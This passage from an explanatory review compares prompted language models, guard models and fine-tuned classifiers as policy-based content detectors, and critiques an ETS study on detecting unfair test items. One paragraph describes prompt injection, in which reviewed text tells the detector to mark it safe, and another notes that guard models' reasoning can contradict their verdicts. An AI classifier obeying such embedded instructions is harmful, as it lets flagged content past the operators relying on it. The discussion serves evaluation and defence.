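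Badhe and Tiwari tested the method on two collections of social media posts and one of consumer contract terms. They used Gemini 4 Argon as the strong model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the classifier.

| Test set | Macro F1, policy only | Macro F1, with learned rules | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, 500 posts | 58.9 | 68.4 | 79 | 37 |
| Social Bias Frames, 350 posts | 69.5 | 73.7 | 49 | 25 |
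| Unfair contract terms, 350 clauses | 74.9 | 86.0 | 46 | 9 |

The gains are substantial, but the method needs 240 to 480 labelled texts for training, far more than prompt self-correction needs. On HateXplain and the contract terms, it used another 200 labelled texts to help choose between versions. The learned rules still made 12% of the previously correct verdicts on HateXplain wrong. One learned exception corrected 16 errors in the training posts, but the model cited it on 63 posts and was right on only 30 of them.

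The rules written for Gemini also worked unchanged with other models. They raised macro F1 on HateXplain by 6.6 points for Gemma 4 and 15.0 points for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. This is a practical advantage over fine-tuning, which has to be repeated for each new model.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released two language models that, unlike general ones, are trained mainly to apply policies. They are gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. Each time a model runs, the developer gives it a policy and a text, and it writes out its reasoning and then a verdict.

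The models are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models and follow the design of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched human experts' judgements to make such answers more likely. OpenAI recommends prompting with a written policy for new or changing harms, for subtle harms that small classifiers handle badly, and when a developer has too few examples to train a classifier.

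OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on three tests. In the first, the model receives several policies at once, and its classification of a text counts as correct only if it is right under every policy. The other two tests use public datasets, ToxicChat and one that OpenAI released with a 2022 paper on moderation.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
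|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

A model can score low in the first column even if most of its individual verdicts are right. For example, a model that was right 95% of the time on each of 15 policies, with independent errors, would score 46%. Specialised training raised the two open models' scores in that column by 13.8 and 11.5 points. On the public datasets, where each text needs only one overall label, the gain was 2.5 to 4 points.

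The comparison with gpt-5-thinking is closer. The larger safeguard model beat it by three points on the multi-policy test, and the smaller one scored about the same. OpenAI was surprised that such small models could match it. But OpenAI used its own multi-policy test and applied its internal policies to the 2022 dataset, so both evaluations may resemble the models' training material. On ToxicChat, with a short prompt written by hand, gpt-5-thinking was slightly better.

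OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Few organisations have that many good labels for their own policies, however. OpenAI gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

A model's written reasoning makes its verdict easier to investigate, but it is not a reliable account of how the model reached that verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found guard models that identified a harm in their reasoning but gave the verdict "safe", and others that described a text as acceptable but flagged it. Both errors became less common when the researchers trained a model only on explanations that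 applied the policy correctly and supported the verdict.

Another weakness is that the text under review is part of the prompt and can contain its own instructions. A user could ask a chatbot to end its reply with a sentence telling any reviewer to mark it as safe. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message told the model to write a phrase that its system instructions prohibited. The smaller safeguard model withheld the phrase 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model it came from. OpenAI ran this test on the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the figures do not measure how often such a trick would work on a detector, but they do suggest that specialised training made the problem worse.

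### Whether models follow the policy they are given

A model can give the right verdict without using the policy, because its earlier training covers what people usually consider harmful. *LPG* tested how often this happens, using conversations that broke one or more rules in a list. It deleted only the broken rules, which made each conversation acceptable under the remaining rules, so the verdict should have changed to "safe".

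It changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82% with reasoning switched on. It changed in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained specifically to apply user-supplied policies. An operator who removed a rule from DynaGuard's policy might therefore find that the detector still enforced it.

When the researchers deleted the policy's whole list of rules, all three models labelled nearly everything safe, and F1 fell below 6%. So having a list of rules affected the verdicts, but the particular rules in it often didn't.

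A second test changed the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdict. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were consistent for 80% of texts, or 89% with reasoning. DynaGuard's were consistent for 87%, but its accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. The accuracy of another guard model, GuardReasoner-3B, rose from 61% to 67%, which suggests that the effect of rule order is largely arbitrary. All these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may perform better.

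The LPG model, which has 4 billion parameters, is an attempt to solve the problem. It outputs the number of any rule that a text breaks. The list of rules varied between training examples, so memorising a list or a rule's position did not help. On a test with shuffled lists and deleted rules, LPG was 72.2% accurate, hardly better than DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. Its lead was much larger, 97% to 82%, on a benchmark whose training set was part of its training data. On an unfamiliar benchmark of policy violations by web agents, its F1 was 78, compared with 77 for a smaller DynaGuard and 88 for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 without such training.

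Larger models also have trouble with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The simplest policies have about 16 rules that apply independently. The second kind has about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions. The third has about 33 rules and replaces familiar ideas of harm with invented concepts, which the model has to learn from the policy. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven of them.

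| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

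When the policy's rules had exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b almost never produced the right list from the whole policy. It did so 42% of the time when Zhang and colleagues asked about each rule separately and supplied only the relevant parts of the policy. Most of its difficulty therefore came from combining the rules. Operators with long policies can use the same approach, but it takes about 29 requests per conversation instead of one, and someone has to work out in advance which exceptions belong to which rule.

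Exact agreement is a demanding standard. On the independent rules, GPT-5.5's lists differed from the reference lists on only about 10% of the rules that appeared in either, and an operator who only needs to know whether to flag a text would see fewer errors than the table suggests. Some of the reference lists must also be wrong. Language models labelled each rule by majority vote, and human experts agreed with them on over 90% of a sample. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about 15% of the 16-rule lists would contain a mistake. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may also score higher.

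When the rules were independent, models often matched keywords without accounting for who was speaking or whether the statement was negated. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes attributed a claim to the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. When the rules had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not apply.

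SafePyramid also helps explain when reasoning is worth using. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at its lowest and highest effort settings, using a score that tolerates small errors. High effort made little difference with independent rules, but it added 5.5 points with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points with the invented concepts. The texts in Kazemi Rad and colleagues' tests mostly involved familiar harms, which could be why gpt-oss-safeguard gained nothing from longer reasoning there.

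Kazemi Rad and colleagues used this difference to design a guard model, AdaGuard. It receives a text and a list of policies, and for each policy it either gives a verdict immediately or reasons first. During training, whenever the model reasoned, the researchers also obtained a verdict without reasoning. They rewarded reasoning most when it corrected a wrong verdict and penalized it most when it made a right verdict wrong. By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used for and changed about 17% from right to wrong, so the net benefit was modest.

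The table gives F1 on policies from 20 categories that AdaGuard had not encountered in training.

| Model | F1, unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters, general model | 88.8 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning only where needed | 88.2 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 |
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 79.6 |

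Selective reasoning was as accurate as constant reasoning. But a general model that had not been trained as a guard had the best result, so an operator who can afford a larger model may not need a specialised one. These results are for user inputs, and a language model wrote both the training and test policies in the same way. Real policies by many authors would be a harder test.

### Sensitivity to wording

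Two prompts that express the same policy can produce different verdicts. Wang and Chang asked GPT-2 whether posts showed "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" and got a macro F1 of 0.55. When they asked about very rude, offensive, toxic, hateful, aggressive or disrespectful language, the score was 0.35. The longer list of adjectives seems to have lowered the score. In their reversed method, a prompt mentioning ethnic slurs and insults to black people scored 0.54 on HateXplain, while one mentioning "offensive or toxic content" scored 0.39. This comparison changes the policy as well as the wording, because HateXplain counts abuse as hate speech only when it is aimed at a group.

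GPT-2 performed so close to chance that its results are weak evidence about current models, which follow instructions far better. However, *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can still change decisions about the same content. In the LPG experiments, reordering the rules was enough to do this.

Anyone can edit a prompt in a minute, but an edit meant to clarify one rule may change verdicts under another. A sensible precaution is to keep a set of labelled texts and run the old and new prompts on all of them. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, because an edit that corrects 20 verdicts and spoils 20 others leaves accuracy unchanged.

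### Unequal error rates across groups

A prompted model has not learned from an operator's labelled examples, so it cannot pick up their biases, but it can still have biases from its earlier training. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 for such biases on online comments labelled for toxicity and for the groups they mentioned. The researchers divided the false positive rate for comments about each group by the rate for comments about Christians, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

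The ratio was 1.89 for comments about Muslims and 1.48 for comments about Jews. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable comments about Christians, it would wrongly flag about 9.5% of those about Muslims and 7.4% of those about Jews. Training a small classifier on the model's internal vectors improved the AUC but raised the ratios to 2.24 and 1.71.

The simplest remedy was to ask the model in the prompt to be as fair as possible, to be fair about religious groups, or to be fair about the particular group, such as Jewish people. None of these requests solved the problem, and false positive rates for Muslims and Jews remained about 40% higher than for Christians. When a request did reduce the gap, the detector became less accurate overall. This is not very surprising, because equal error rates depend on thousands of verdicts, while the model judges one comment at a time without a record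 of its other verdicts.

A second remedy corrects the scores afterwards. A small additional model adjusts the odds that a comment is toxic. If the original score is 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Halving them gives 0.75 to 1, or a score of 0.43, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Training minimises

KL(new scores ‖ original scores) + λD

The first term measures how far the new scores have moved from the original ones. D measures how much the scores for acceptable comments differ between groups, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The method needs comments with group labels only during training. It reduced the gap between groups without much loss of AUC. It also worked on a larger version of PaLM 2 without retraining, though accuracy fell more.

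The third remedy adds the same kind of penalty while training the classifier. This gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy for classifiers trained on internal vectors, but an operator who only writes prompts can't use it.

Specific exceptions in the prompt may work better than a general request for fairness. Badhe and Tiwari measured how often posts that were not hateful, but mentioned a particular group, received the label "hate speech". These are the results on HateXplain for the six groups with more than ten such posts:

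| Group mentioned | Posts | Policy only | With learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 11 | 82% | 64% |
| African people | 23 | 61% | 35% |
| Muslims | 19 | 58% | 21% |
| Gay people | 29 | 31% | 0% |
| Refugees | 17 | 24% | 0% |
| Women | 29 | 14% | 0% |

The rate fell for every group in the table, and across all eight groups in the study it fell from 41% to 17%. But the gap between posts about Jewish people and posts about women narrowed only from 68 percentage points to 64, and that figure is very uncertain because one group had only 11 posts.

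On Social Bias Frames, the same method instead raised the false alarm rate from 7% to 19%, or from two posts to five out of 27. With the policy alone, the model had mostly missed hateful posts that relied on hints and stereotypes, so more of LEDGER's rules targeted them. Macro F1 improved, but the model also began flagging some acceptable posts about the same groups.

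## A direct comparison on generated test questions

Researchers have mostly tested the three kinds of detector on different texts and under different policies, so F1 scores from separate papers are a poor guide to which detector is better. Stowe and colleagues at Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test publisher, ran all three kinds on the same generated texts. They wanted a filter that would remove unfair material before human reviewers read it. Their study is small and some of its published figures conflict, but it covers a policy that ready-made detectors do not.

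### The texts and the test sets

The dataset contains 601 texts that GPT-4 wrote for an English test. Each is the main text that a question would refer to, such as an advertisement for a house-hunting service, without the question itself. The dataset includes only texts that ETS's experts had rejected, because accepted material has to stay secret. The experts marked 118 of the texts (19.6%) as rejected at least partly for fairness.

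The other 483 texts count as acceptable here, but experts had rejected them too, for reasons other than unfairness. The detectors therefore had to separate unfair texts from texts with different faults. In regular use, a detector would also see many good texts, and the study doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag those.

The experts distinguished two kinds of fairness problem. A text has an outside-knowledge problem if it favours people with knowledge, skills or experience that the test is not supposed to measure. For example, a text about barbecues on the 4th of July could disadvantage people who don't know American customs. A text has an emotional problem if it could upset or distract some candidates. The experts found outside-knowledge problems in 57 texts and emotional problems in 74; 13 texts had both and are included in each count. Stowe and colleagues give no figure for how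 well the experts agreed.

The texts for training and the main test came in four formats: short texts to read aloud, talks, passages to complete, and schedules or similar information. The researchers set aside 48 of these texts for validation and 48 for the main, in-domain test. Half of each set was problematic. They used two other formats, conversations and written requests, only for an out-of-domain test of 66 texts, 15 of which were problematic.

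The out-of-domain texts come from the same test and fall under the same guidelines, so the change is milder than moving a detector from tweets to chatbot replies. But the mix of problems is different. Of the 15 problematic out-of-domain texts, 11 depend on outside knowledge and only five could upset candidates. In the four training formats, upsetting content is more common, with 69 cases against 46 that depend on outside knowledge. A detector that is better at recognising upsetting content will therefore do worse on the out-of-domain texts, even if the new formats themselves have no effect on its performance.

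### Results for the three kinds of detector

The table shows the best fine-tuned classifier in the in-domain test, the better topic filter, and three versions of the best prompt. DeBERTa is an encoder similar to BERT. The topic filter uses BERTopic clusters that a person marked as restricted or allowed. The "data-driven" prompt lists what experts had objected to in labelled texts. The few-shot versions add three problematic and three acceptable texts, and in self-correction, GPT-4 rewrites the prompt after its errors. The F1 scores are from the paper's appendix, and the counts are calculated from the precision and recall given there.

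| Method | Caught, of 24 | False alarms, of 24 | F1, in-domain | Caught, of 15 | False alarms, of 51 | F1, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 10 | 0 | 0.58 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Topics from the data | 7 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Data-driven prompt | 13 | 5 | 0.62 | 7 | 8 | 0.47 |
| Data-driven prompt, few-shot | 16 | 4 | 0.73 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Data-driven prompt, few-shot and self-correction | 17 | 3 | 0.77 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 |

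On the in-domain texts, the prompt with both additions did best. It classified 38 of the 48 texts correctly and DeBERTa 34, so the gap between their F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.58 reflects a difference of only four correct classifications. The plain data-driven prompt classified only 32 correctly but had a higher F1 than DeBERTa, because F1 doesn't count acceptable texts that a detector correctly passes, and DeBERTa passed all the acceptable texts.

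DeBERTa flagged texts conservatively, which probably lowered its recall. Only about one in eight of its training texts was problematic, compared with half of the test texts, and a classifier trained on such a set tends to give low scores. Stowe and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data, but they do not mention adjusting the classification threshold. DeBERTa raised no false alarms, so they had room to lower the threshold. Some of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting could therefore come from how readily each method flags a text.

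DeBERTa also needed more labelled data than the few-shot prompt, with about 440 training texts compared with six examples. These counts somewhat understate the labelled data used for prompting, because a person studied labelled texts to write the data-driven prompt, and every method used the 48 validation texts for tuning.

The topic filter correctly classified 27 of the 48 in-domain texts, only three more than a filter that never flagged anything. But its performance dropped the least on the new formats, where it outscored DeBERTa. The filter relies on topic, which can stay the same when the format changes, as when a text about an illness is written as a conversation.

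The most striking result is that the best in-domain method's F1 fell from 0.77 on in-domain texts to 0.22 on out-of-domain texts. A small part of the drop comes from prevalence, since half of the in-domain texts were problematic but only 23% of the out-of-domain ones were. If the method had kept the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.66. The rest of the drop reflects worse detection, as the method caught 71% of the problematic in-domain texts but only 13% of the problematic out-of-domain ones.

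### What examples and self-correction contributed

Stowe and colleagues tried the same additions on the 53-token generic prompt and on the short guideline prompt, which lists eight rules. Each cell shows the in-domain F1, then the out-of-domain F1.

| Version | Generic prompt | Short guideline prompt | Data-driven prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.47 |
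| Self-correction | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
| Few-shot | 0.62 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.73 / 0.50 |
| Few-shot and self-correction | 0.60 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.22 |

On in-domain texts, most of the improvement came from the six examples. With them, the generic prompt, which had caught one problematic text in 24, performed as well as the plain data-driven prompt. Someone with a handful of good examples could apparently avoid much of the work of writing a detailed policy, at least for texts in familiar formats.

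The case for self-correction is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On its own, self-correction improved the two weak prompts on the test but worsened the data-driven prompt, which it had improved from 0.70 to 0.77 on the validation texts. Adding it to the few-shot prompts made two of the three worse in-domain. The headline result came from the data-driven prompt with both few-shot examples and self-correction, which caught one more text and raised one fewer false alarm than the same prompt with few-shot examples alone.

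The out-of-domain scores show almost the opposite pattern. Self-correction alone raised the generic prompt's score from 0 to 0.42 and the guideline prompt's from 0.35 to 0.48. Adding examples alone raised the generic prompt's score only to 0.13 and lowered the guideline prompt's to 0.21. With the generic prompt and examples, GPT-4 flagged just one of the 66 texts. The examples all came from the training formats, and GPT-4 may have treated them as typical of what it should flag, then found nothing similar in a conversation or an email. A rewritten prompt states general rules, which are easier to apply to a new format. The few-shot data-driven prompt doesn't fit this explanation, since it had the best out-of-domain score, though perhaps its long list of prohibitions outweighed the examples.

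### Why the longest prompt failed

In validation, GPT-4 caught only one of the 24 problematic texts with the long guideline prompt, for an F1 of 0.08, even though this 1,081-token prompt should have described the publisher's policy most fully. It caught six with the short guideline prompt and 14 with the data-driven prompt. Stowe and colleagues dropped the long prompt.

The summary's contents may explain this result. Stowe and colleagues summarised the full guidelines with GPT-4's help, and much of the summary is background for test writers. This includes competing definitions of fairness, a caution that score differences between groups do not prove bias, and a recommendation for a diverse team of writers. None of this helps a model decide whether a short advertisement for a gym is acceptable. The summary gives only a few examples from the full guidelines' list of topics to avoid, such as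 abduction and drug use. Many of its restrictions also exempt content that is relevant to the test, but GPT-4 had no way to determine what was relevant.

The data-driven prompt, by contrast, consists almost entirely of things to look for: car accidents, disease, golf, housing shortages, Fahrenheit, acronyms. Every base prompt ended by asking whether the text broke the instructions, which makes much more sense after a list of prohibitions than after a discussion of fairness. Prompt length may also have made the task harder, but the study can't separate its effect from that of vague wording. In practice, guidelines written for staff usually need rewriting before a model can apply them.

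### Outside knowledge is harder to detect than upsetting content

Stowe and colleagues also measured recall separately for the two kinds of problem, over both test sets combined.

| Method | Outside knowledge | Upsetting content |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 8% | 75% |
| Topics from the data | 26% | 59% |
| Short guideline prompt | 29% | 9% |
| Data-driven prompt | 47% | 50% |
| Data-driven prompt, few-shot | 36% | 56% |
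| Data-driven prompt, few-shot and self-correction | 24% | 59% |

DeBERTa seems to have learned to recognise little besides upsetting content. The topic filter has a similar weakness, because upsetting texts tend to share subjects and vocabulary, while texts that require outside knowledge do not. A mention of golf or Fahrenheit also looks harmless outside a test.

The plain data-driven prompt handled the two problems about equally well. Adding examples and self-correction raised its recall for upsetting content but halved its recall for outside knowledge. This version had the best overall score, yet it missed about three-quarters of the outside-knowledge problems. A publisher most concerned about outside knowledge might prefer the plain prompt, despite its lower F1. The short guideline prompt had higher recall for outside knowledge than for upsetting content, and the first four of its eight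 rules concern regional, specialist or otherwise unfamiliar content.

These percentages are less reliable than the scores in the appendix, because the two sets of figures conflict. For example, BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, has a recall of 0% for both kinds of problem in this breakdown, but according to the appendix it caught 10 of the 24 problematic in-domain texts.

The figures in the most important rows also conflict, though less obviously. DeBERTa caught 12 problematic texts across both tests, so a recall of 75% means that at most 16 texts had upsetting content. The best prompt caught 19 problematic texts. If these included 59% of those 16, or about nine, the other ten or so must have been outside-knowledge problems. At a recall of 24%, the test sets would need to contain about 40 such problems, but they contain at most 35. The general pattern is believable because the two kinds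 of text are worded so differently, but the exact percentages are too unreliable to base decisions on.

### Other conflicts in the published figures

The paper gives its best in-domain score as 0.79 in the abstract, 0.773 in the introduction and 0.77 in the appendix. The last two are the same result rounded differently, since 17 correct flags and three false alarms give an F1 of 34/44. The 0.79 also appears in the abstract of the version that Stowe and colleagues published in workshop proceedings in June 2024, but it matches no test score in the appendix. It may be left over from an earlier draft.

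The paper is also inconsistent about which prompt did best on the out-of-domain test. In the introduction, it is a short generic prompt with self-correction, at 0.462. In the discussion of results, it is the generic prompt with both self-correction and examples. In the appendix, those two versions score 0.42 and 0.13, and the few-shot data-driven prompt scores highest, at 0.50.

This matters for one of the paper's main conclusions, that small encoders are competitive on new formats. The discussion section bases that conclusion on RoBERTa-base, another relative of BERT, which it places 0.04 behind the best method. The appendix has no out-of-domain result for RoBERTa-base. It lists RoBERTa-large instead, with an F1 of 0.22, and its best encoder is BERT-base, at 0.32. On those figures, the topic filter was reasonably competitive, but the encoders were not.

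Two errors in the paper could mislead a reader who looks up a single number. The appendix lists the few-shot generic prompt with an out-of-domain precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.13. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.80, by far the best in the study. An F1 of 0.13 with perfect precision requires a recall of about 0.07, or one problematic text in 15, so the 0.67 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.067. The discussion also gives 75% as the share of outside-knowledge problems that DeBERTa caught, but in the paper's own breakdown that figure is for upsetting content, and outside-knowledge problems were DeBERTa's worst category.

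The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. It gives the dataset's size as 620 texts in some passages and 601 in others, and it describes seven formats but lists six. Apart from the misprint, the precision and recall figures in the appendix correspond to whole numbers of texts and agree with the F1 scores to within a hundredth. They are the best figures to use where the paper is inconsistent.

### What 114 test texts can establish

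Even the correct figures have wide confidence intervals. The best method caught 17 of the 24 problematic in-domain texts, a recall of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.85. DeBERTa caught 10, a recall of 0.42, with an interval of about 0.25 to 0.61. The intervals overlap slightly. A proper comparison would count the texts that only one of the two methods caught, but the published totals do not include those counts.

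The out-of-domain test is weaker still, because each problematic text changes recall by 0.07. The few-shot data-driven prompt came first with five texts caught, and its interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.58. The self-corrected guideline prompt caught seven but also raised seven false alarms, which gave it almost the same F1. Any ranking of the methods on this test would depend heavily on two or three texts.

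Some differences are too large to put down to chance. The generic prompt caught one in-domain text and the data-driven prompt caught 13, which is strong evidence that GPT-4's general standard of fairness did not match the publisher's. The best method's detection rate fell from 17 in 24 to 2 in 15, though this could reflect the different mix of problems as well as the new formats.

The in-domain precision of 0.85 needs adjusting for the share of problematic texts before anyone uses it for planning. Suppose GPT-4 writes 1,000 texts and 20% are problematic, about the same share as in the full dataset. The best method would catch about 142 of the 200 problematic texts. Its false positive rate was 3 in 24, so it would also flag 100 of the 800 acceptable texts. Precision would be 142 / 242, or about 0.59. Three false positives are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Its plausible range is about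 4% to 31%, which puts precision anywhere between roughly 0.36 and 0.80.

The 20% is probably too high because it is a share of only the rejected texts. If ETS had accepted half of the texts GPT-4 wrote, only about 10% of the total would have had a fairness problem, and precision would be about 0.39 with the same error rates. DeBERTa's perfect precision is also uncertain, because a classifier that raised no false alarms in 24 texts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

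A filter with a precision of 0.59 could still be useful to a test publisher. If the publisher discarded all 242 flagged texts, human reviewers would receive the other 758, of which 58 would be problematic. The share of problematic texts among those they review would fall from 20% to under 8%. The publisher would also lose 100 acceptable texts, but a model could replace them cheaply. Stowe and colleagues intend the methods for this kind of use and warn against relying on any of them without human review.

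DeBERTa dates from around 2021, and GPT-4, which both wrote and judged the texts, is several generations behind current models. A newer model might flag Fahrenheit as a problem in an international test without being given examples, so the scores are best treated as a record of what these methods achieved in 2024. Anyone can repeat the comparison with current models because the dataset is public, but a high score would need careful interpretation, since newer models may have encountered the texts during training.

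### Later work on reviewing test items

Test publishers have since used far more generated material, but people remain responsible for fairness. According to ETS's *Trust as a product feature*, close to 80% of the organisation's test content now starts as an AI draft, and each item goes through a structured fairness and accessibility review before use. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024) describes a similar process for the Duolingo English Test, an online language test. Trained reviewers check generated items for quality, fairness and bias, and for faults typical of language models, such as invented facts.

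Human reviewers are also inconsistent. In the *Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence in Measurement and Education Conference (AIME-Con)* (2025), Niu, Bradley and colleagues analyse 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations and report detection rates of 39.1% for Asian raters and 28.7% for White raters. Their simulations suggest that diverse teams of eight to ten people would be more reliable than smaller, more uniform ones. Although the study covers the safety of conversations rather than the fairness of tests, fairness reviewers also have to guess how a text will affect people from other backgrounds.

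In the same proceedings, Afrin, Ha and colleagues report a comparison similar in design to the ETS study. They tested fine-tuned models, few-shot prompting with GPT-4 and models based on hand-chosen text features on AI-written drafts of clinical exam questions. The task was to predict whether experts would find a draft a helpful starting point, so the comparison provides little evidence about fairness.

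Much larger datasets are available for test items in general. *Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) used 52,759 English and mathematics items from American state tests for grades 3 to 11. The testing programme had permanently rejected 34% of them, for reasons ranging from confusing wording to poor statistics in trials with students. The task was to predict from an item's text whether it had been rejected.

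Maeda and Lu fine-tuned one DeBERTa model on the items. They also had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, write a two-sentence critique of each item, and fine-tuned a second DeBERTa model on the critiques. A small network then combined the vectors from the two DeBERTa models.

| Method | AUC | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, asked to accept or reject | 0.50 | 17% | 0.23 |
| DeBERTa on item text | 0.76 | 56% | 0.59 |
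| DeBERTa on critiques | 0.72 | 52% | 0.55 |
| Both combined | 0.80 | 64% | 0.64 |

Qwen3's own verdicts were no better than chance, but its critiques improved DeBERTa's results. Whether the critiques were positive or negative had little to do with this. They presumably helped by describing an item's content in other words, and DeBERTa learned from past decisions which descriptions went with rejection. Qwen3-0.6B is tiny by current standards and had no examples to follow, so its poor result with direct prompting is not evidence against prompting in general.

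Fairness was among the combined model's weakest areas. The model caught only 27% of the items that the programme had rejected for bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility. Of the items rejected on these grounds, 91% were English items. The model's recall for all rejected English items was 49%, so the subject explains only part of the low recall on fairness. Maeda and Lu suggest that fairness judgements depend on cultural knowledge that is hard to get from an item's text, and they conclude that human review of fairness remains essential.

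The 27% figure is uncertain. Only 19% of the rejected test items had a usable record of the reason, which leaves roughly 340 items spread over nine categories. The model's input also left out the reading passages and pictures that went with an item, and an upsetting passage could be the only reason for a rejection. Its training data used a single label for items that were unfair, too hard or badly worded, so training gave little reward for recognizing unfairness in particular. A classifier trained only on fairness decisions might do better, if a publisher had enough of them.

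Maeda and Lu also calculated the effect of a publisher lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, reasoning that generated items cost little to replace. Recall for all rejected items rose to 90%, but the model also flagged 58% of the good items. Out of 1,000 items with the same rejection rate, about 311 would be left, including about 34 that should have been rejected. They do not report how many of the unfair items this lower threshold would catch.

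Another approach starts from candidates' answers instead of reviewers' opinions. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Measuring DIF normally requires answers from many candidates in each group. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict it from an item's wording and to pick out the words responsible, which would let a writer revise an item before anyone takes the test.

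A group difference is not necessarily unfair, and most of the words Maeda and Lu found seemed to reflect skills that the exam was meant to measure. They also trained their models only on human-written items that had already passed strict checks for bias. They warn that such models may therefore miss bias in AI-generated items, even bias obvious to a human reviewer.

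## Fine-tuning against prompting: the wider evidence

On ETS's test material, the best prompt beat the fine-tuned classifiers, which had only about 440 training texts. Fine-tuning usually wins in larger studies of hateful, harmful and biased text, where classifiers train on thousands of labels. Its lead shrinks or disappears when the training labels come from a different source than the test texts, or when a written definition captures what the annotators flagged.

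Two 2024 papers on general text classification also concluded that small fine-tuned models could outperform larger prompted ones. *Language Models for Text Classification* (Edwards and Camacho-Collados, 2024) compared fine-tuned RoBERTa encoders with prompted LLaMA and Flan-T5 models on 16 datasets, a few of them about hate, offence or toxicity. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared small fine-tuned models with prompted GPT-4 and Claude Opus on four tasks, such as judging the tone of economic news. None of the four tasks concerned harm, and the prompted models are now several generations old.

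### What thousands of labels add

Reddit's communities, called subreddits, have their own rules and volunteer moderators. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models could learn to reproduce the moderators' decisions in 15 subreddits. From each, they took 5,000 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 5,000 that had stayed up. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters, on 8,000 of these comments and tested them on the other 2,000. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters. Every model received the comment, the one before it and the subreddit's rules.

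On average, the fine-tuned models had 11.5% higher accuracy and 25.7% higher recall than the prompted models. The body of the paper reports a 22% lead in recall when comparing only the best model of each kind. Mistral NeMo classified 77.9% of comments correctly and caught 77.7% of those that moderators had removed, compared with 65.8% and 44.7% for GPT-4o. Command R+ had the highest precision, at 85.5%, about eight points above the best fine-tuned model.

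These figures come from test sets in which half the comments had been removed, but Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 5% of comments in popular subreddits are antisocial. At that prevalence, the same error rates would give both Mistral NeMo and GPT-4o a precision of about 15%, though Mistral NeMo would still detect far more of the antisocial comments.

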